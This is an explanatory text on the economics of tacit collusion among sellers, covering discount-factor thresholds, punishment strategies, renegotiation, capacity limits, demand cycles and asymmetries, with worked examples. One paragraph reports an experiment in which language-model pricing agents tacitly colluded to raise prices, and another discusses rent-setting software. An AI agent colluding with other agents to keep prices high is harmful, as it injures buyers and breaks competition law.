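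The European Commission and some courts have nevertheless treated growth as an obstacle to collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to entry, because the formula assumes a fixed number of sellers but a growing market may attract more. In their simple entry model, a newcomer appears in each later period with probability μ, sets its price at cost for that period and leaves. Two established sellers then need a δ of at least 1/(2 − μ), which is about 0.56 if the chance of entry is one in five.

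In a market that grows by 5 per cent a period, two sellers need a δ of at least 0.48. If they also face a one-in-five chance of entry each period, they need at least 0.53, slightly more than in a market with neither growth nor entry. Growth therefore helps sellers keep a high price where patents or other barriers keep newcomers out, but may hinder them where entry is easy.

The discount factor δ can also change over time. Dal Bó (2002), in *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*, shows that collusive prices depend on both the level of δ and how much it varies. Suppose that in each period two sellers learn, before choosing their prices, whether δ is 0.8 or 0.3, with equal chances. A constant δ of 0.55, the average, would be enough to keep the price at 60. But in a period when δ is 0.3, the future profits from always charging 60 are worth only about 533, less than the 800 a seller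 gains by undercutting. The sellers could still charge 60 when δ is 0.8 if they lowered the price to about 31.70 when δ is 0.3.

Greater patience can even prevent collusion if a price war can bankrupt a rival. In Wiseman's *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, a firm's chance of surviving a price war depends on its financial strength, which changes randomly over time. Under some conditions, including no entry, patient firms start a price war immediately and continue until at most one remains. Winning removes the competition permanently, which is worth more to a patient firm. The standard model lacks this motive because no firm can drive a rival out.

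### How many sellers could keep a high price?

The table below gives the largest number of sellers who could keep a price above cost at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, assuming they see every price cut and respond at the next opportunity. In the last column, the market also has a one-in-ten chance of closing each year.

| Sellers can change prices | Most sellers, if the market continues | Most sellers, if it may close |
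|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 21 | 7 |
| Once a month | 246 | 78 |
| Once a week | 1,066 | 337 |
| Once a day | 7,481 | 2,368 |

Weekly price changes would therefore allow about a thousand sellers to keep the monopoly price. Even with a substantial risk that the market will close, hundreds could do so. When the number of sellers is large, the limit is roughly 20 years divided by the time it takes to respond, so halving the response time doubles the limit.

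Ellison concludes that the model is numerically "giving the wrong answer". He argues that a discount factor of 0.99 is reasonable for a month or less and would let a hundred firms collude perfectly, yet economists don't think this typically happens. He thinks the most important reason is probably that price cuts are hard to detect. Sellers in most markets are patient enough to satisfy the condition, so impatience usually can't explain why prices stay low.

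Patience affects prices in experiments that vary it directly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had pricing agents built on the language model DeepSeek-R1 compete repeatedly, and told them to maximise profit over shorter or longer periods. Two patient agents charged about 22 per cent more than the one-shot equilibrium price. A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one charged about 10 per cent more, and two short-sighted agents charged roughly the equilibrium price.

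Prices also depended on the number of sellers. Three patient agents charged 36 per cent more than the one-shot equilibrium price, four charged 11 per cent more, and five charged 3 per cent more. This fall fits a critical discount factor that rises with the number of sellers, but that cannot explain why three agents charged more than two.

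## Is punishing for ever the best punishment?

Under grim trigger, a single price cut ends the high price permanently for all sellers, including those who didn't cut. A harsher punishment might deter sellers who are less patient. A shorter punishment might deter price cuts just as well and do less damage if somebody cuts the price by mistake. Sellers who could talk after a price cut might decide not to punish at all.

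### Short and severe punishments

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, shows that when players discount the future, each has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is the most severe credible punishment for that player. If the players respond to any departure from the agreed plan by switching to the culprit's worst equilibrium, they deter everything a credible threat could deter. Abreu calls this set of punishments an optimal penal code. With n players, they need only n + 1 plans, one to follow at the start and one to punish each player. Each player's punishment is the same whatever the departure, so there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime".

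A player may be tempted to depart from its own punishment. Earlier theorists dealt with this by having players punish anyone who failed to punish, then anyone who failed to punish that player, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that these punishments may have to become more and more severe, which is impossible if players discount the future. Abreu instead restarts the punishment whenever a player departs from it.

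His earlier paper, *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986), applies the idea to sellers who choose quantities. The most severe punishment that treats all sellers alike is known as stick and carrot. The sellers flood the market for one period (the stick) and then return to the most profitable output they can sustain (the carrot). If any seller deviates from either, they repeat the stick in the next period.

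In the quantity-setting version of the running example, two sellers make 20 units each and earn 800. The table compares a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium with a single period of severe punishment.

| | Return to the one-shot equilibrium | Stick and carrot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of punishment | Forever | One period |
| Output of each seller | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Price | 46.70 | 33.30 |
| Profit of each seller per period | 711 | 444 |
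| Critical discount factor | 0.53 | 0.28 |

*Optimal Collusion with Limited Liability* (Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel, 2012) sets out the two conditions behind the last column. A seller who departs from the high price gains 100 but earns 444 instead of 800 in the next period, a loss of 356. A seller who departs from the stick also gains 100, because its best response to the other's 33.3 units earns it 544 instead of 444. It then faces another stick, so it too loses 356 in the next period. Neither departure pays if 356δ is at least 100, which means that δ is at least about 0.28. With a δ of 0.4, sellers can hold the price at 60 with this punishment, but only at about 56.60 if they rely on the one-shot equilibrium.

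More patient sellers can push the value of the punishment down to zero, which is the minmax profit. Suppose δ is two thirds and each seller makes 80 units in the punishment period. Buyers won't take 160 units even at a price of zero, so each seller loses its whole production cost of 1,600. Returning to a profit of 800 per period from the next period onwards is worth 1,600 today, which offsets that loss. A seller who refuses to take part can earn at most zero, by making nothing, and then faces the same punishment again, so it gains nothing by refusing.

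At a δ of 0.28, the stick and carrot still leaves the sellers with a positive profit. According to *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), harsher punishments exist in that case, but they treat the sellers differently from one another and are much more complicated. Somewhat less patient sellers might therefore be able to sustain the price too.

Severe punishments require sellers to take heavy losses, which lenders or regulators may not allow. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues cite a study of Quebec which found that after the provincial government set a minimum price for petrol, price wars became less severe but lasted longer, and average margins hardly changed. In their own model, a longer punishment usually makes up for only part of the lost severity.

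### Why severity adds nothing in the plain price game

When each seller can serve the whole market, a permanent return to pricing at cost holds every seller to the minmax profit of zero, so a penal code can change the form of the punishment but can't make it harsher.

The sellers could, for instance, replace a long price war at cost with a short one below cost. They can credibly threaten to charge 10 for one period, though not forever. With two sellers and a δ of 0.9, each loses 450 in that period and then returns to earning 800 per period, so the punishment and what follows are worth −450 + 7,200 = 6,750 to each. A seller who refuses to take part earns zero that period and faces the same punishment in the next, which is worth 6,075 after discounting, so it does better to accept the loss. A seller who slightly undercuts the price of 60 gets about 1,600 + 6,075 = 7,675, less than the 8,000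 from keeping to that price.

At a δ of 0.5, the sellers need a punishment price of about 3.40, at which each loses 800. That loss is just enough to deter undercutting, and it is also the most a seller would accept in exchange for a return to the high price. At a δ of 0.45, deterring a price cut would require a loss of 978, but neither seller would accept more than 655. The threshold is therefore a δ of 0.5, the same as under grim trigger.

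Limited capacity can leave a seller with some buyers even when its rivals charge less. Suppose two sellers can each supply only 50 units, and the buyers who value the good most buy first from the cheaper seller. However low B's price, A can charge 35, sell 15 units and earn 225, so 225 is its minmax profit. A also earns 225 on average in the one-shot equilibrium, in which both sellers choose prices at random between 24.50 and 35. *Collusion with capacity constraints under a sales maximization rationing rule* (Notsu, 2018) attributes this result for two equal sellers to Brock and Scheinkman. Here too, no punishment is harsher than a return to the one-shot equilibrium.

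The result depends on which buyers get the cheaper units. Notsu considers luxury goods whose richest buyers won't spend time queuing for a bargain. The seller with the higher price then keeps the buyers willing to pay the most, which raises its minmax profit. To hold sellers' profits to this higher level, Notsu uses a stick-and-carrot punishment of uncertain length. Both sellers charge a low price for a period, and a public random draw then decides whether they return to high prices or repeat the punishment.

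*Optimal Penal Codes in Price-setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (Lambson, 1987) shows more generally that credible punishments can hold sellers to their minmax profits under any of the usual rules for allocating buyers. In *Essays on collusion with capacity constrained firms*, Dechenaux studies two sellers and finds two-phase punishments that sustain collusion in cases where those in earlier work fail.

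With three sellers of unequal size, a return to the one-shot equilibrium can be too mild a punishment. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, study a market in which every buyer will pay up to 1 for one unit and costs are zero. Suppose there are 100 buyers, and the sellers can supply 10, 60 and 70 units. The largest seller can always earn 30 by charging 1 to the 30 buyers the others can't supply, so it never charges less than 30/70, or about 0.43. The smallest can therefore earn about 4.3 by selling its 10 units just below that price. Compte and colleagues show that it earns more than this in the one-shot equilibrium, but that patient sellers can credibly punish it by holding it to this amount.

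### How long must a price war last?

Suppose now that the sellers respond to a price cut by charging cost for T periods and then return to the agreed price. With n sellers, one who undercuts gains n − 1 times its usual profit once, and loses its usual profit in each of the next T periods. It keeps to the agreed price if

δ + δ² + … + δ^T ≥ n − 1,

or, after summing the left-hand side,

δ(1 − δ^T) / (1 − δ) ≥ n − 1.

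If T grows without limit, this becomes the grim-trigger condition, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With two sellers, a price of 60 and a δ of 0.9, a seller gains 800 by undercutting. A one-period price war costs it 720 in today's terms, which is too little to deter undercutting, but a two-period war costs it 1,368. With four sellers, the gain is 1,200. A three-period war costs the seller 976 and a four-period war costs it 1,238, so the war must last at least four periods.

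| Sellers | Shortest sufficient war, δ = 0.9 | Shortest sufficient war, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 periods | 2 periods |
| 4 | 4 periods | 4 periods |
| 6 | 8 periods | 6 periods |
| 8 | 15 periods | 8 periods |
| 9 | 21 periods | 9 periods |
| 10 | Forever | 10 periods |

A price war at cost has to last at least as many periods as there are sellers, because each later loss counts for less than the same amount today. Very patient sellers need only that many periods. Sellers who are only just patient enough for grim trigger, such as ten sellers with a δ of 0.9, need a permanent punishment unless they are willing to charge less than cost.

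The length of a threatened price war affects profits only if one starts, for instance because a seller cuts its price by mistake. With two sellers and a δ of 0.9, an accidental price cut under grim trigger costs each seller future profits worth 8,000 at the start of the punishment, while a two-period war costs each only 1,520. Short wars have an even greater advantage when sellers can't see each other's prices, because a war may then start even though nobody has cut the price.

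The war price doesn't have to equal cost, but it can't be much higher. A solved exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare adds a second condition for two sellers: neither should want to undercut the war price, knowing that this would restart the war. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the war price is 30, so that each seller earns 350. A war of two periods is too mild to deter an undercut at 60. A war of three periods would deter it, but then a seller would rather undercut at 30 and earn 700 than wait for the war to end. At a war price of 25, two periods are enough and neither seller wants to undercut.

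### Would sellers punish if they could talk again?

Subgame perfection rules out threats that a single seller would refuse to carry out, but it allows threats that all the sellers would rather drop. Suppose A has cut its price to 59 and both sellers are about to charge 20 forever. If they can talk, B might propose that they overlook the cut and go back to 60. At a δ of 0.9, returning to 60 is worth 8,000 to each seller, while the punishment is worth nothing to either. But if A expects B to forgive it, the threat no longer deters A from undercutting, which earns it 1,600 today and 7,200 in later profits, a total of 8,800, compared with 8,000 from keeping to the price.

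In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin call it inconsistent to argue that sellers can sustain a high price because they would otherwise charge cost forever. If the sellers believe they can sustain the high price, they have no reason to give it up after one of them cheats. Bernheim and Ray independently published the same objection to grim trigger that year.

Grim trigger can still deter price cuts when there is some chance of forgiveness. Suppose that after a price cut the sellers either forgive it immediately, with probability q, or punish it forever. With two sellers and a δ of 0.9, undercutting is worth 1,600 + 7,200q, which is less than the 8,000 from keeping the price high if q is below about 0.89. With four sellers, q has to stay below about 0.67. The objection therefore holds only if sellers are very likely to forgive.

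Whether they would forgive depends partly on whether they can communicate. Members of a cartel who meet to fix the price can also meet to repair the agreement. Sellers who collude tacitly can't make an explicit offer, but either could signal a willingness to end the war by charging 60. This costs nothing, since a seller earns zero at a price of 20. But the other seller might undercut the new price instead of matching it.

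To exclude threats that sellers would all prefer to drop, Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if what the players do after one history is never worse for all of them than what they do after another. Grim trigger fails this test because both sellers earn 800 per period if nobody has deviated and zero if somebody has. Charging 20 after every history passes because the sellers' plan never changes, so they have no better one to return to.

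### Punishments that favour the punisher

Players can avoid the problem by making the punishment unequal. If the victim of a departure does at least as well during the punishment as before it, the victim has no reason to forgive. Farrell and Maskin prove that two sufficiently patient players can sustain payoffs of v₁ and v₂ in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if they have a suitable punishment for each player. During player 1's punishment, player 2 must get at least v₂, and player 1 must get less than v₁ even if it plays its best response. The same must hold with the roles reversed.

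The prisoner's dilemma allows such punishments. Take the earlier version, with 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 6 and 0 if only one player defects. A player who has defected can make amends by cooperating for one period while the other defects. The victim then gets 6 instead of 5, so it wouldn't want to skip the punishment. The culprit gets 0. If it refused, it would gain 1 today but lose 5 tomorrow, when it would have to make amends instead of returning to cooperation. This works if δ is at least 0.2, which is also the threshold for grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with showing that the possibility of renegotiation doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain in this game.

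Price competition is less favourable. Suppose B must earn at least 800 while it punishes A. If B charges a fixed price that earns it 800 or more, A can charge slightly less and take all of that profit, so B can't protect its own profit and also keep A's below 800. Farrell and Maskin use this argument to show that zero profit is the only weakly renegotiation-proof outcome if the sellers punish each other with fixed prices.

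B can get around this by choosing its price at random. In the running example, B could draw a price between about 24 and 60 while A charges more than 60 and sells nothing. B chooses the probabilities so that A can expect at most 300 from any price in that range. A higher price would earn A more if it were the cheaper seller, but would make that less likely. B, meanwhile, earns about 802 on average. With a δ of 0.9, two periods of this punishment are enough to deter A from undercutting, and B has no reason to forgive A. However, B would always rather charge 60 than the price it has drawn. Farrell and Maskin assume that players can check each other's random draws afterwards, which is a strong assumption for competing firms.

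In general, if B limits A to a fraction m of the monopoly profit, B itself can earn a fraction m(1 − ln m). Two patient sellers can therefore sustain the full monopoly profit only if each normally gets a share s with

s(2 − ln s) > 1,

which means more than about 31.8 per cent. In the example, each must earn more than about 509 of the 1,600. An equal split survives, but a very unequal one doesn't, because the larger seller would normally earn too much to come out ahead from punishing the smaller one. Under grim trigger, a sufficiently patient seller would keep to the price for any positive share.

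Farrell and Maskin also propose a stricter test. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would be better for both. The random punishment fails this test because it wastes profit. When it starts, with a δ of 0.9, A can expect an average of 648 per period and B about 800. Both would prefer to share the monopoly profit from then on, with 700 for A and 900 for B. Farrell and Maskin report that no equilibrium of the price-setting duopoly passes this test when δ is close to 1.

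If the sellers choose quantities, some equilibria do withstand renegotiation. B can punish A by producing the monopoly output of 40 while A produces nothing. B then earns 1,600, and A could earn at most 400 by deviating. Total profit during the punishment is still as high as possible, so no other arrangement would make both sellers better off.

Patient sellers may still be able to hold a high price when they can talk to each other. Farrell and Maskin admit that the strict test may demand too much, because the alternative that tempts the players may not be credible either. Under Pearce's more lenient definition, sellers can keep a punishment that is bad for everyone if no milder one could sustain the same kind of cooperation. The profit they lose because they can renegotiate then approaches zero as δ approaches 1. In a different model of price competition between two firms, Maskin and Tirole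 found an equilibrium that passes the strict test and in which the firms share the monopoly profit. With three or more sellers, it isn't clear who would have to agree to forgive, since some of them could make a separate deal.

### The objection to pricing at cost

Grim trigger has another weakness, which doesn't depend on sellers talking to each other. Once punishment starts, it requires them to charge 20 forever. In a single round, a seller who charges 20 earns nothing whatever its rival does. If it charges 21 instead, it still can't make a loss, and it earns a profit whenever the rival charges 21 or more. Game theorists call a price of 20 weakly dominated for this reason, and many of them doubt that a sensible player would choose it.

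A shorter price war that restarts after any deviation gives sellers a reason to carry out the punishment. Suppose two sellers with a δ of 0.9 punish by charging 20 for two periods, and the war restarts if either charges anything else. At the start of the war, following this rule is worth 6,480 to each seller. Raising the price earns nothing today and delays the return to 60 by a period, which reduces the value to 5,832. A seller that expects its rival to follow the rule therefore strictly prefers to charge 20, even though it earns nothing in the current period.

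Sellers who can quote only whole numbers have a simpler remedy, because they can punish with the other one-shot equilibrium, in which both charge 21. A seller that charged anything else would lose its profit of 39.50, so each strictly prefers to carry out the punishment. This threat is slightly milder than a price of 20, so the critical discount factor for two sellers rises from 0.50 to 0.51. If sellers can set prices in pennies, they can punish at 20.01, and the critical discount factor is about 0.5001.

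## How do capacity limits, changing demand and differences between sellers alter the condition?

The threshold of 1 − 1/n applies when any seller can serve the whole market, demand is steady, and all sellers offer the same good at the same cost. Few markets meet all these conditions. Changing them usually affects both what a seller gains by undercutting and what it loses in the price war that follows, so the threshold can move either way.

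### When sellers cannot serve the whole market

In Brock and Scheinkman's price-setting model, each seller can produce up to a fixed number of units at a constant cost per unit. If the cheapest seller runs out, the remaining buyers go to the next cheapest. A seller that undercuts gains less than it would without capacity limits, because it can't serve everyone. But a price war also hurts it less, because its rivals can't serve everyone either and may leave it some buyers.

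Suppose four sellers in the running example each charge 60 and earn 400, and each can produce only 20 units. A seller who undercuts sells all 20 at a margin of just under 40 and earns 800, a gain of 400. In a price war, its three rivals can supply at most 60 units, so it can always charge 30, sell 10 units and earn 100. In the one-shot equilibrium, the sellers choose prices at random between 25 and 30, and each earns 100 on average. The price war therefore reduces each seller's profit by 300 per period, and the critical discount factor is 400/(400 + 300) = 4/7, or about 0.57. It would be 0.75 if each seller could supply all 40 units that buyers want at a price of 60.

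| Capacity of each of four sellers | Gain from undercutting | Loss per period in a price war | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 1,200 | 400 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 800 | 400 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 400 | 300 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 240 | 144 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 80 | 16 | 0.83 |
| 10.5 | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |

As each seller's capacity falls from 40 to 20 units, the sellers need less patience, mainly because an undercutting seller has less to sell. Below 20 units, the four sellers together can't produce the 80 units that buyers want at a price of 20. Prices then stay well above cost even in a price war, and the threat of a price war weakens faster than the temptation to undercut.

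The threshold approaches 1 as capacity falls to 10, where the four sellers together can just produce the monopoly output of 40. If each can produce 10 + x units, where x is small, a seller who undercuts gains 40x by selling x more units at a margin of 40. In a price war, everyone produces at full capacity and the price falls to 60 − 4x. Each seller then earns (40 − 4x)(10 + x) = 400 − 4x², so it loses only 4x² per period. When x is 0.5, a seller who undercuts gains 20 once and loses 1 in each later period. At a capacity of exactly 10, the sellers charge 60 even in a single round and have no need to collude.

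With two sellers, limited capacity makes collusion harder until their joint capacity falls to the monopoly output. An undercutting seller with a capacity of 50 can still take the whole market at a price of 60, but it earns 225 per period in a price war instead of nothing, so the critical discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.58.

### More sellers can mean a higher price

If each seller's capacity is fixed, a new seller brings extra capacity into the market. This lowers the price in a price war, which strengthens the threat of one, but it also leaves each seller a smaller share of the collusive profit. Brock and Scheinkman show that the first effect can outweigh the second when there are few sellers. In the table below, each seller can produce 20 units.

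| Sellers | One-shot price | Critical discount factor for a price of 60 | Highest price they can hold at δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.67 | 56 |
| 4 | 25 to 30 | 0.57 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.67 | 52 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.75 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 20 |

At a δ of 0.6, three sellers can't hold the price at 60 because a price war would only bring it down to 40. A fourth seller makes the price war severe enough to hold 60. From the sixth seller onwards, extra capacity doesn't make the punishment any harsher because the one-shot price has already fallen to cost. The highest price the sellers can hold then declines gradually. Without capacity limits, three or more sellers with this δ would have to charge 20.

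Brock and Scheinkman illustrate the consequences for entry with doctors who can practice in either Chicago or Los Angeles. Chicago's weather makes it less attractive, so more doctors choose Los Angeles. Doctors there have more idle time, which makes the threat of price competition more severe and lets them sustain higher fees than doctors in Chicago. In the model, subsidizing new sellers never benefits society, because the newcomers join the collusion and much of their capacity stands idle. Brock and Scheinkman don't recommend restricting entry, however, because the model leaves out too much.

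Capacity also matters when the numbers of buyers and sellers grow in equal proportion. Suppose demand doubles to 200 − 2p and the number of sellers doubles from four to eight. With unlimited capacity, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.875, because each seller could now take a market twice as large. But if each can produce only 30 units, a seller that undercuts still earns 1,200 instead of 400, and a price war still reduces profits to zero, so the threshold remains 0.67 however many times the market doubles.

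Brock and Scheinkman state this result without exceptions, but their formulas give a slightly different answer when sellers choose prices at random in the one-shot equilibrium. With a capacity of 20, doubling the market reduces each seller's one-shot profit from 100 to 50 and the threshold from 0.57 to 0.53. In either case, replication doesn't undermine collusion in this model. The model assumes that every seller sees every price, which may be harder in large groups.

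Capacity limits can also nearly eliminate the difference in the required δ between sellers who set prices and sellers who choose quantities. Without limits, a seller's gain from departing is n − 1 times its loss per later period if sellers set prices, and (n + 1)²/(4n) times if they choose quantities. Four price-setters therefore need a δ of 0.75, compared with 0.61 for four quantity-setters. If no seller can produce more than 20 units, the figures are 0.57 and 0.58. The limit removes most of the gain from undercutting on price but barely affects a quantity-setter, which would raise its output to only 25 units without it.

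### Why booms are a problem

Demand also varies over time. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) assumes that sellers learn how strong demand is just before they set their prices, and that today's demand does not help predict tomorrow's.

Let Π be the market's profit this period at the monopoly price, and let A be its average over all periods. A seller who undercuts gains (n − 1)Π/n today and loses future profits worth δA/(1 − δ)n. It keeps to the monopoly price if

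(n − 1)Π ≤ δA / (1 − δ).

The gain from undercutting, on the left-hand side, rises with current demand, while the loss from punishment, on the right-hand side, is the same in every period because today's demand doesn't change what sellers expect in the future. Sellers are therefore most tempted to undercut during a boom, when they can win more buyers but the punishment is no larger than usual.

For example, suppose there are two sellers and the market's profit is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so A is 1.5. In a slack period, neither undercuts if δ is at least 0.4. In a boom, the condition is 2 ≤ 1.5δ/(1 − δ), which requires a δ of at least 4/7, or about 0.57. If profit were always 1.5, a δ of 0.5 would be enough.

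Sellers with a δ between 0.5 and 4/7 can still collude if they accept less than the monopoly profit in booms. Let x be the market's profit in a boom at the price they choose. Average profit is then (1 + x)/2, and neither seller undercuts in a boom if

x ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 + x)/2, or x ≤ δ / (2 − 3δ).

At a δ of 0.55, x can be at most about 1.57. Suppose the number of buyers in the running example doubles in a boom, raising the monopoly profit from 1,600 to 3,200. The sellers can charge 60 when demand is slack, but in a boom they have to limit the market's profit to about 2,514 by charging about 41.50. If there were even more buyers, they would have to charge less to stay within the same limit.

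Rotemberg and Saloner call these low prices "price wars", although no seller has cheated or is being punished. The sellers lower the price in advance because they know that one of them would undercut a higher price.

If costs rise with output, the price need not keep falling as demand grows. In one of Rotemberg and Saloner's examples, with five sellers, the price rises with demand, then falls, and eventually rises again. When demand is very high, an undercutting seller wouldn't want to serve all the extra buyers, so the temptation to undercut stops growing. If sellers choose quantities instead of prices, a boom doesn't always increase the temptation to cheat. It does with linear demand, but in Rotemberg and Saloner's example the price still rises in booms and falls only relative to the monopoly price.

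In American data from 1947 to 1981, Rotemberg and Saloner found that when national output grew one percentage point faster, the price of cement relative to other prices grew 0.4 to 0.9 points more slowly. Economists had generally thought that price wars happen in recessions, and a leading textbook gave cement as an example. Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledge that something they left out, such as changes in capacity, might explain their result.

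They also point to American carmakers, whose output rose by 45 per cent in the boom year of 1955. Bresnahan had earlier found that competition best explained prices in that year, while collusion best explained them in 1954 and 1956. Members of the railway cartel between Chicago and New York departed from the agreed rates most often in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and the railways carried more grain in those years than in any other year from 1880 to 1886. Low rates may have attracted some of that grain. But the lakes, a competing route, were closed for at least as long in those three years as in any of the others, which suggests that demand for rail transport really was high.

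### Predictable cycles

Real booms usually last more than one period, and sellers can often tell whether demand is rising or falling. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, therefore let expected future demand change over the cycle. They agree that the gain from undercutting is greatest in a boom, but find that collusion is hardest in a recession, because sellers then have less future profit to lose from a price war.

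For example, suppose the monopoly profit in a market with two sellers cycles through 2, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6 and 3. The table shows how patient the sellers must be to resist undercutting around the peak, if they expect to charge the monopoly price in every later period.

| Demand | Market's profit | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 9 | 0.52 |
| At its peak | 10 | 0.61 |
| Falling | 9 | 0.66 |

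A seller gains the same amount by undercutting in either of the periods when profit is 9. It would give up its share of the next two profits, 10 and 9, if demand is rising, but only its share of 6 and 3 if demand is falling, when the next boom is several periods away. Sellers with a δ of 0.65 could therefore charge the monopoly price while demand is rising and at its peak, but would have to charge less just after the peak. Haltiwanger and Harrington find more generally that, at a given level of demand, the price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

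Later models show that this pattern depends on how demand changes and on capacity. According to *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997), collusive prices may rise in booms if fast growth tends to be followed by more fast growth, and fall if it tends to be followed by slow growth. In Knittel and Lepore's *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (2006), sellers choose their capacity. If capacity is expensive enough, prices at a given level of demand are generally lower in booms than in recessions, the reverse of Haltiwanger and Harrington's result. Whether prices rise or fall with the business cycle is therefore not enough to show whether sellers are colluding.

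Sellers could avoid cutting prices in booms if they didn't know demand was high. In the example with profits of 1 and 2, two sellers who set prices without knowing the state of demand always expect a profit of 1.5, so a δ of 0.5 is enough. At a δ of 0.55, they could charge 60 in every period instead of dropping to 41.50 in booms.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study an intermediary, such as a shared pricing algorithm, that observes demand and decides what to tell the sellers. To maximise the sellers' profits, the intermediary reports the exact level of demand when it is below a threshold, and otherwise reports only that demand is high. Prices then stay fixed when demand is above the threshold, and buyers pay more at every level of demand than they would if sellers could observe demand themselves.

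Sugaya and Wolitzky compare their model with the case of RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords and which the US Department of Justice sued in August 2024. They think the limited evidence fits the model, because rents seem to respond more readily to weak demand than to strong demand.

### Unequal shares and costs

If sellers divide the market unequally, the one with the smallest share is the most tempted to undercut. A seller with a share s of the market's profit gains the remaining 1 − s by undercutting and loses s in each later period, so it keeps to the high price only if δ is at least 1 − s. If two sellers split the market 70 to 30, the larger one needs a δ of only 0.3 but the smaller one needs 0.7, so the high price lasts only if δ is at least 0.7.

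Sellers who meet in more than one market can use that contact to keep prices above cost. Suppose A and B are the only sellers in one market and share a second, equally profitable market with C. All three have a δ of 0.6, which is high enough to keep prices above cost with two equal sellers but not with three. A and B give C 40 per cent of the second market, just enough to stop it from undercutting, and take 30 per cent each.

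If each market yields 1,600, A would gain 1,120 by undercutting in the second market and lose future profits worth only 720 there. In the first market, it would gain 800 and lose 1,200. If undercutting in either market starts a price war in both, A would do best to undercut in both at once if it undercut at all. It would then gain 1,920 and lose 1,920, so it has no reason to undercut. The threat of losing profits in the first market keeps the price high in the second.

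Differences in cost create a harder problem, because an efficient seller loses less in a price war. Suppose A's cost is 20 per unit and B's is 30. In a single round, A can charge just under 30, take the whole market and earn about 700. If they share the market equally at 60, A earns 800, so a price war costs it only 100 per period. Undercutting B would earn A an extra 800 in one period, so A needs a δ of at least about 0.89 to keep to the shared price, while B needs only 0.50.

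A larger share for A reduces its temptation to undercut but increases B's. At a price of 60, the best compromise gives A 64 per cent of the buyers. Both sellers then need a δ of at least 0.64, which is still more than the 0.50 that two sellers with equal costs need.

A harsher punishment could remove the difference. In another equilibrium of the single round, both sellers charge 20 and all the buyers go to A. A then earns nothing, so the threat of this outcome brings the threshold for an equal split back to 0.50. But B would have to charge less than its own cost and rely on A to serve every buyer. If A raised its price, B would lose 10 on each of 80 units.

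Unequal capacities have a similar effect. In the same market, where 100 buyers will each pay up to 1 for one unit and costs are zero, two sellers with a capacity of 75 each need a δ of 0.50. If the capacities are 90 and 60 instead, the larger seller can always earn 40 from the buyers its rival can't serve. With an equal split it earns 50, so a price war costs it only 10, while undercutting gains it 40. It therefore needs a δ of 0.80.

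If the sellers divide the market in proportion to their capacities, both need a discount factor of at least 0.60, which is the larger seller's share of total capacity. Compte and colleagues extend this formula to more than two sellers, provided that the largest seller's rivals together can't serve the whole market. A merger that makes the largest seller larger can then make collusion harder, even though it reduces the number of sellers.

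### Unequal patience

Obara and Zincenko showed that when some sellers are more patient than others, the average discount factor across all sellers must reach 1 − 1/n. The average matters because each seller needs a share of at least one minus its own discount factor, and the shares can't add up to more than 1.

Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, considers how sellers with different discount factors (δ) would bargain over prices and market shares. If both sellers in a duopoly have a δ above 0.5, they split the market equally even though one is more patient, because neither needs a larger share to keep to the agreement.

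Two sellers who differ in patience could both do better by trading early profits for later ones. The impatient seller values early profits relatively more, so it can take more buyers at first and give some of them up over time. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, derives such a path, in which less patient firms start with the largest share and gradually give it up to more patient ones.

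The impatient sellers can't give up their whole market share, because they would then undercut. Suppose three sellers have discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. They need at least 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the market, which leaves 20 per cent to distribute. If the most patient seller eventually receives all of it as a reward for waiting, the final shares are 30, 20 and 50 per cent. Obara and Zincenko find that the most patient and the most impatient firms tend to dominate the market in the long run.

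If the sellers also have capacity limits, the average discount factor they need depends on the price and rises as the price approaches the monopoly level. Sellers who can't hold the monopoly price may therefore be able to hold a lower one, which is impossible in the plain price game.

### Products that are not identical

If sellers offer different products, such as competing brands, a small price cut attracts only some of the rival's buyers, so undercutting is less profitable. But the punishment is also milder, because each seller keeps some loyal buyers in a price war and the one-shot price stays above cost.

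In this version of the running example, the two sellers still sell 20 units each when both charge 60, but not all buyers switch to the cheaper seller when prices differ. The first column of the table shows how many units a seller loses to its rival if it raises its price by 1.

| Units lost to the rival | One-shot price | Gain from undercutting | Loss per period in a price war | Critical discount factor |
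|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46.70 | 100 | 89 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 33.30 | 550 | 356 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 23.60 | 758 | 661 | 0.53 |
| All (identical products) | 20 | 800 | 800 | 0.50 |

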